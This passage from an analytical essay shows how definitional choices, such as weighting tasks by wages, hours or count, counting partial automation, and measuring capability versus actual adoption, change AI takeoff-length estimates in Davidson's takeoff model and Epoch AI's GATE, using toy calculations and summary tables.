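The last column uses a toy model from one of Davidson's footnotes, in which automation speeds up further automation. Progress is 1/r times as fast as it would be without feedback, where r is the share of tasks still to be automated. This matches the lower limit for output, since automating a fraction x of research multiplies research work by at least 1/(1 − x). r falls steadily from 0.8 at 20% automation to zero at full automation, averaging 0.4, so takeoff lasts 0.4 × 8, or 3.2 years.

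Feedback thus makes takeoff 2.5 times shorter, about the same as in Davidson's full simulations. There, automation cuts the best-guess takeoff from about twelve years to five. The toy model is useful for comparing definitions, but its lengths in years are too short to use as forecasts. (It would give even shorter ones if research sped up by the maximum that the CES formula allows. Takeoff would then last about one year.)

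With feedback, going from 20% to 30% of tasks automated takes nine months in the toy model, while going from 90% to 100% takes about 18 days. A definition that moves the start of takeoff can therefore change takeoff's length far more than one that moves the end by the same number of percentage points.

### Relabelling and real changes

The AI in the table can't be both 7 and 8.5 years away from full automation. The rows disagree because they all use the same curve from effective compute to tasks, although Davidson drew that curve for tasks weighted by pay. (*Takeoff speeds report* defines a task's weight as the money people earned doing it in 2020, divided by everything they earned.)

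A forecaster who prefers to weight tasks by hours should estimate a new curve. Suppose the AI that keeps records took 10^32 FLOP to train. At that point, the curve for hours should pass through 30%, the curve for counts through 20%, and the curve for wages through 15%. All three should reach 100% at 10^36 FLOP. Full automation is then four orders of magnitude away, or eight years without feedback, under any of the weights, and the choice of weight affects only whether takeoff counts as having begun.

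The choice of weight doesn't change the model's feedback loop, in which AI speeds up research, as long as the forecaster estimates the size of that speedup separately. If the forecaster uses the headline percentage of tasks automated instead, changing the weight will speed up or slow down the simulated research even though the AI's abilities are the same.

The output column can't be fixed in the same way, because only one of its entries can be right. If wages are the only cost, the CES formula needs wage shares, and the ceiling is 1.6 times. The 2.9 in the hours row is a mistake, not the result of an equally valid definition.

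Splitting record-keeping into three tasks causes the same problem. It raises the share by count to three in seven, so the time left appears to fall from 8 years to 5.7 without feedback, and from 3.2 to 1.6 with it, although neither the AI nor the work has changed.

Weights that change over time move the start of takeoff much further. In the earlier example with complements, AI reaches 20% by current weights only when it can do 71% of tasks by base-year weights. A takeoff that starts at that point lasts 2.9 years without feedback and about five months with it. Someone who compared the five months with Davidson's three years might conclude that the forecasts differ about AI, when they may differ only in when they count takeoff as starting.

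### Leaving tasks out and stopping short of 100%

Changing the set of tasks can move both the start and the end of takeoff. Suppose attending to clients (task E) doesn't count as cognitive and is the last task that AI learns. The remaining tasks account for 85% of all wages. AI reaches 20% of this shorter list when it has automated 17% of all the work, and 100% when it has automated 85%.

| | All five tasks | Without E |
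|---|---|---|
| Takeoff starts at | 20% of all work | 17% of all work |
| Takeoff ends at | 100% of all work | 85% of all work |
| Length without feedback | 8 years | 6.8 years |
| Length with feedback | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |

Leaving out E makes takeoff shorter when the model has no feedback, but slightly longer when it does. Takeoff starts and ends earlier, which adds three points from the slow part and removes fifteen from the fast part.

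The set of tasks matters more in GATE, because its simulated investors look ahead. GATE assumes that AI can replace people in all work, including physical work, without robots. Investors therefore expect an enormous payoff from full automation, and at the default settings they immediately put 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and attributes it to the model's simplifications, including leaving out the need for robots. A narrower set of tasks would reduce the payoff, which would probably reduce investment and slow automation.

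Reserving tasks for people has little effect on the length of takeoff but a large effect on what happens afterward. If automation stops at 90%, takeoff lasts 7 years instead of 8 without feedback, and 3.15 years instead of 3.2 with it. But if reserved tasks stay in the set and never count as automated, the automated share can't reach 100%, so a takeoff defined as ending at 100% never finishes.

Reserving a tenth of tasks for people also limits output permanently. With ρ at −0.5 and a fixed number of workers, unlimited AI can multiply output by at most 1,000 if everyone moves into the reserved tasks, and by at most 100 if nobody can move. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, output can grow at most 27-fold even if everyone moves.

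Wages may depend even more on the last few tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse once machines can do everything, because another machine can then always replace a worker. But if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priests and judges, labour can stay scarce and wages can keep growing. A model that counts these jobs as automated once machines could do them, and assigns them to machines, can therefore forecast collapsing wages where a model that counts only the jobs machines actually do would forecast rising ones.

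### Partial automation and looser tests

In the earlier economy, where AI saves people 60% of their time on every task, the automated share is 0% under the end-to-end rule, so full automation appears to be ten years away on the same straight line, or five years with feedback. Measured by time saved, the share is 60%, and full automation appears to be four years away, or 0.8 years with feedback. Under the threshold rule the share is 100%, so full automation appears already complete with or without feedback.

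Davidson avoids choosing among these rules by treating each task as a lowest-level subtask, small enough that AI can either do it or not. This works inside the model, but anyone checking the model against real jobs still needs a rule.

A looser test also reduces the effective compute AI needs to pass the 20% mark. Suppose it lowers that requirement from 10^32 FLOP to 10^31 but leaves the requirement for 100% unchanged. The gap between the two requirements grows from four orders of magnitude to five, and takeoff lengthens from 8 years to 10 without feedback, or from 3.2 to 4 with it. If the test also lowered the requirement for 100% tenfold, takeoff would both start and end earlier, and its length would stay at 8 years without feedback or 3.2 with it.

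These calculations assume a constant speed before feedback, which is less accurate for short gaps. Developers can quickly raise the fraction of the world's chips used for the largest training run, until they reach a limit. Davidson estimates that a gap of two orders of magnitude would take two or three years to cross with human investment alone, instead of the four that a constant speed implies. A stricter test that halved the gap could cut the length of takeoff by more than half.

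### What counts as automated today

A takeoff model also has to be consistent with existing AI. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. If the inputs implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, he redrew every input except the requirement for 100% automation.

This filter mostly removes simulations with wide gaps. Suppose a simulation sets the requirement for 100% of tasks at 10^31 FLOP and the gap at seven orders of magnitude. AI would then need only 10^24 FLOP to do 20% of tasks. Developers had already completed a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the time of the report, so the simulation would imply that takeoff began years ago, and the filter would remove it. The filter lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. According to Davidson, this shortens the median takeoff from about five years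 to four.

A looser definition of "automated" would change which simulations pass. According to exposure ratings published in 2023, AI could speed up between 15% and 47% of tasks. A forecaster who counted all of those as automated would have to raise the 1% limit or reject simulations that correctly described the AI of the time. With a higher limit, more simulations with wide gaps would pass, and takeoff would be up to about a year longer.

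GATE starts with 10% of tasks already automated, which is ten times Davidson's limit for the economy, although it came out less than two years after his report. Epoch AI based the 10% partly on spending on computing, which reached about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s. Automated tasks receive so little of total spending in GATE's production function that this 0.1% implies computers do 10% of tasks. GATE counts long-automated work such as reading printed characters, whereas Davidson asks what recent AI could readily take over. The two starting values are compatible, but applying Davidson's filter to GATE's 10% would reject a realistic description of the economy.

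The share of tasks automated also triggers the investment boom in Davidson's model, at a point he calls "wake up". After that, spending on chip research grows by 17% a year instead of about 4%, and the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit. Davidson gives two figures for wake-up, 6% and 3% of tasks. Weighting tasks by hours instead of wages could matter as much as the choice between these figures, because it doubles the share for AI that does only record-keeping.

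An earlier wake-up would probably bring both the start and the end of takeoff forward. But it could also make takeoff longer, because developers would use up more of the quick gains from buying chips before takeoff starts at 20% automation. GATE has no wake-up trigger, since its investors act on what they expect AI to do later.

### Delays in adoption

Delays in adoption don't directly affect Davidson's takeoff length, which is based on what AI is able to automate, but they can greatly change a length based on what firms have actually automated. Suppose firms take four years to adopt AI that can do 20% of tasks but only one year to adopt AI that can do 100%, perhaps because stronger AI can install itself. A takeoff that lasts 8 years measured by ability then lasts 5 years measured by use, and one that lasts 3.2 years by ability lasts about two months by use.

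Mixing the two tests can make takeoff negative. If takeoff starts when firms have automated 20% of tasks and ends when AI could do 100%, its length falls from 3.2 years to −0.8, meaning AI could do every task almost ten months before firms had automated the first 20%. Similarly, Davidson expects the gap between AI that actually adds $10 trillion a year to GDP and AI that could overpower humanity to be many years shorter than his model predicts, and possibly negative.

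These examples leave out a real effect in the other direction. Slow adoption in AI companies and chip factories would also delay the later stages of takeoff, because AI can't speed up research if nobody uses it.

### Davidson's results and the inputs that matter most

Among Davidson's simulations in which AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2100, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, and the 10th to 90th percentiles run from 0.8 to 12.5 years. (One passage in his report gives the upper figure as about 11.) After allowing for delays and sudden jumps that the model leaves out, Davidson keeps a median of 3 years but widens the range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

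The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary that accompanies the online version, gives a median of 3.6 years. It describes the weights as shares of 2020 output, while the *Takeoff speeds report* uses shares of pay. This wording probably doesn't explain the different result. The summary's median date for full automation is also two years later, which suggests that the inputs changed.

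Davidson tested how much each input affects the length of takeoff by moving it from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. He ranks the most important as follows:

1. The effective compute needed for AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. How much of the benefit is lost when more researchers work at the same time.
4. How much better algorithms get for each increase in research.
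5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How tightly the tasks that AI can't do limit research.
7. How far AI can make up for less training by thinking longer.

The compute required to automate 100% of cognitive tasks has a large effect on takeoff length. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 FLOP to 10^31, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

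This ranking mixes definitions with facts about AI. The size of the gap depends on what counts as 20%, and the requirement for 100% depends on whether the list includes tasks such as guiding a plumber's hands. Part of the uncertainty in the first two inputs may therefore be uncertainty about definitions.

Besides comparing what AI can perform with what it can automate, Davidson publishes one other comparison from the same simulations. Measuring takeoff by research tasks in software and hardware instead of tasks in the whole economy raises the median from 2.9 years to 4.3. AI research may be easier to automate, so takeoff measured this way can start earlier, before automation has sped up progress much.

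Davidson's summary of the results doesn't compare weighting tasks by wages, hours and count. The toy calculations suggest that switching between these weights would matter less than the main uncertainties about AI. In the example with feedback, switching changes the time left by about a year, while Davidson's 10th and 90th percentiles are almost twelve years apart. Using current weights, changing the rule for partial automation or switching to actual use can matter much more.

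Epoch AI describes GATE's results as forecasts that depend on the chosen assumptions, not as its own predictions, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns. So a half-year difference between two definitions could easily be smaller than the model's error.

### Measuring takeoff without task shares

A forecaster can avoid some of these choices by measuring takeoff through world output. *Takeoff speeds report* also considers how long growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, calls takeoff slow if output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles in one year.

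Christiano's measure needs no list of tasks and allows comparisons with history. Each of the five doublings of world output since 1913 took more than half as long as the one before it, so nothing in that period comes close to a fast takeoff. A four-year doubling after a 24-year one would be a sixfold speedup, and Davidson counts a change of fourfold or more as fast. Like any measure based on growth, Christiano's can miss advances in AI that bottlenecks keep from raising output.

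Davidson also suggests counting how many copies of human-level AI the world could run, for example by using the year when it could run 10 billion. This measures how much work AI could do even after the share of tasks it can do reaches 100%. The forecaster still has to define human-level AI, which Davidson defines as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks.

Since 2025, some forecasters have used time horizons like those METR measures. They extend the trend until AI can handle programming projects long enough for it to replace a company's programmers, then estimate how much effective compute that would take. This milestone is easier to test than the automation of a fifth of the world's cognitive work, and it covers the work that most directly speeds up AI development.

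However, such a forecast may still use a task share. To estimate how much AI helps before it can replace programmers, forecasters may draw a curve for the fraction of coding tasks it has automated. They set the curve to 100% at the compute needed for the programming milestone, adjust it to match how much AI speeds up coding today, and put the resulting fraction into a CES formula. The weights and the rule for partial automation then matter again, but for a much narrower set of tasks.

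Other recent work estimates how much AI speeds up research. METR, for example, estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of improvement. A speed-up already includes the effects of partial automation and bottlenecks, so nobody has to decide whether a half-automated task counts as automated. But a given speed-up doesn't correspond to a single share of tasks automated. With ρ at −0.5, AI could double the amount of research work by automating anywhere from 21% to 50% of research tasks, depending on how much AI labour is available. A speed-up is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have improved without AI.

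Forecasters can also extrapolate AI companies' revenue. If sales tripled every year, they would take a little over four years to grow from $100 billion to $10 trillion, the value Davidson gives to AI at the 20% mark. Revenue is easier to check than a list of tasks, but when it reaches a milestone also depends on AI's price and how quickly firms adopt it.

### How much each choice changes the result

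The table shows the effects of these choices in the toy model and the invented examples. "Time left" is the time from the AI described in the row to 100% automation, and "length" is the duration of the whole takeoff. The row for a new task uses the earlier example in which people check the work of AI that has automated record-keeping and drafting.

| Choice | Direction of the effect | Without feedback | With feedback |
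|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by hours instead of wages, with A automated | Time left looks shorter | 8.5 to 7 years | 3.6 to 2.5 years |
| Split A into three tasks and weight by count | Time left looks shorter | 8 to 5.7 years | 3.2 to 1.6 years |
| Use current weights instead of base-year weights | Takeoff starts later, so length falls | 8 to 2.9 years | 3.2 to 0.4 years |
| Leave out task E as not cognitive | Takeoff starts and ends earlier | 8 to 6.8 years | 3.2 to 3.3 years |
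| Add the new task of checking AI's work | Time left looks longer | 6.5 to 7.1 years | 2.1 to 2.5 years |
| Count time saved instead of end-to-end completion, with 60% saved on every task | Time left looks shorter | 10 to 4 years | 5 to 0.8 years |
| Loosen the test so that AI reaches 20% with a tenth of the compute | Takeoff starts earlier, so length rises | 8 to 10 years | 3.2 to 4 years |
| End takeoff at 90% because people reserve a tenth of tasks | Length falls slightly | 8 to 7 years | 3.2 to 3.15 years |
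| Measure actual use, with delays of four years at 20% and one year at 100% | Takeoff starts much later, so length falls | 8 to 5 years | 3.2 to 0.2 years |
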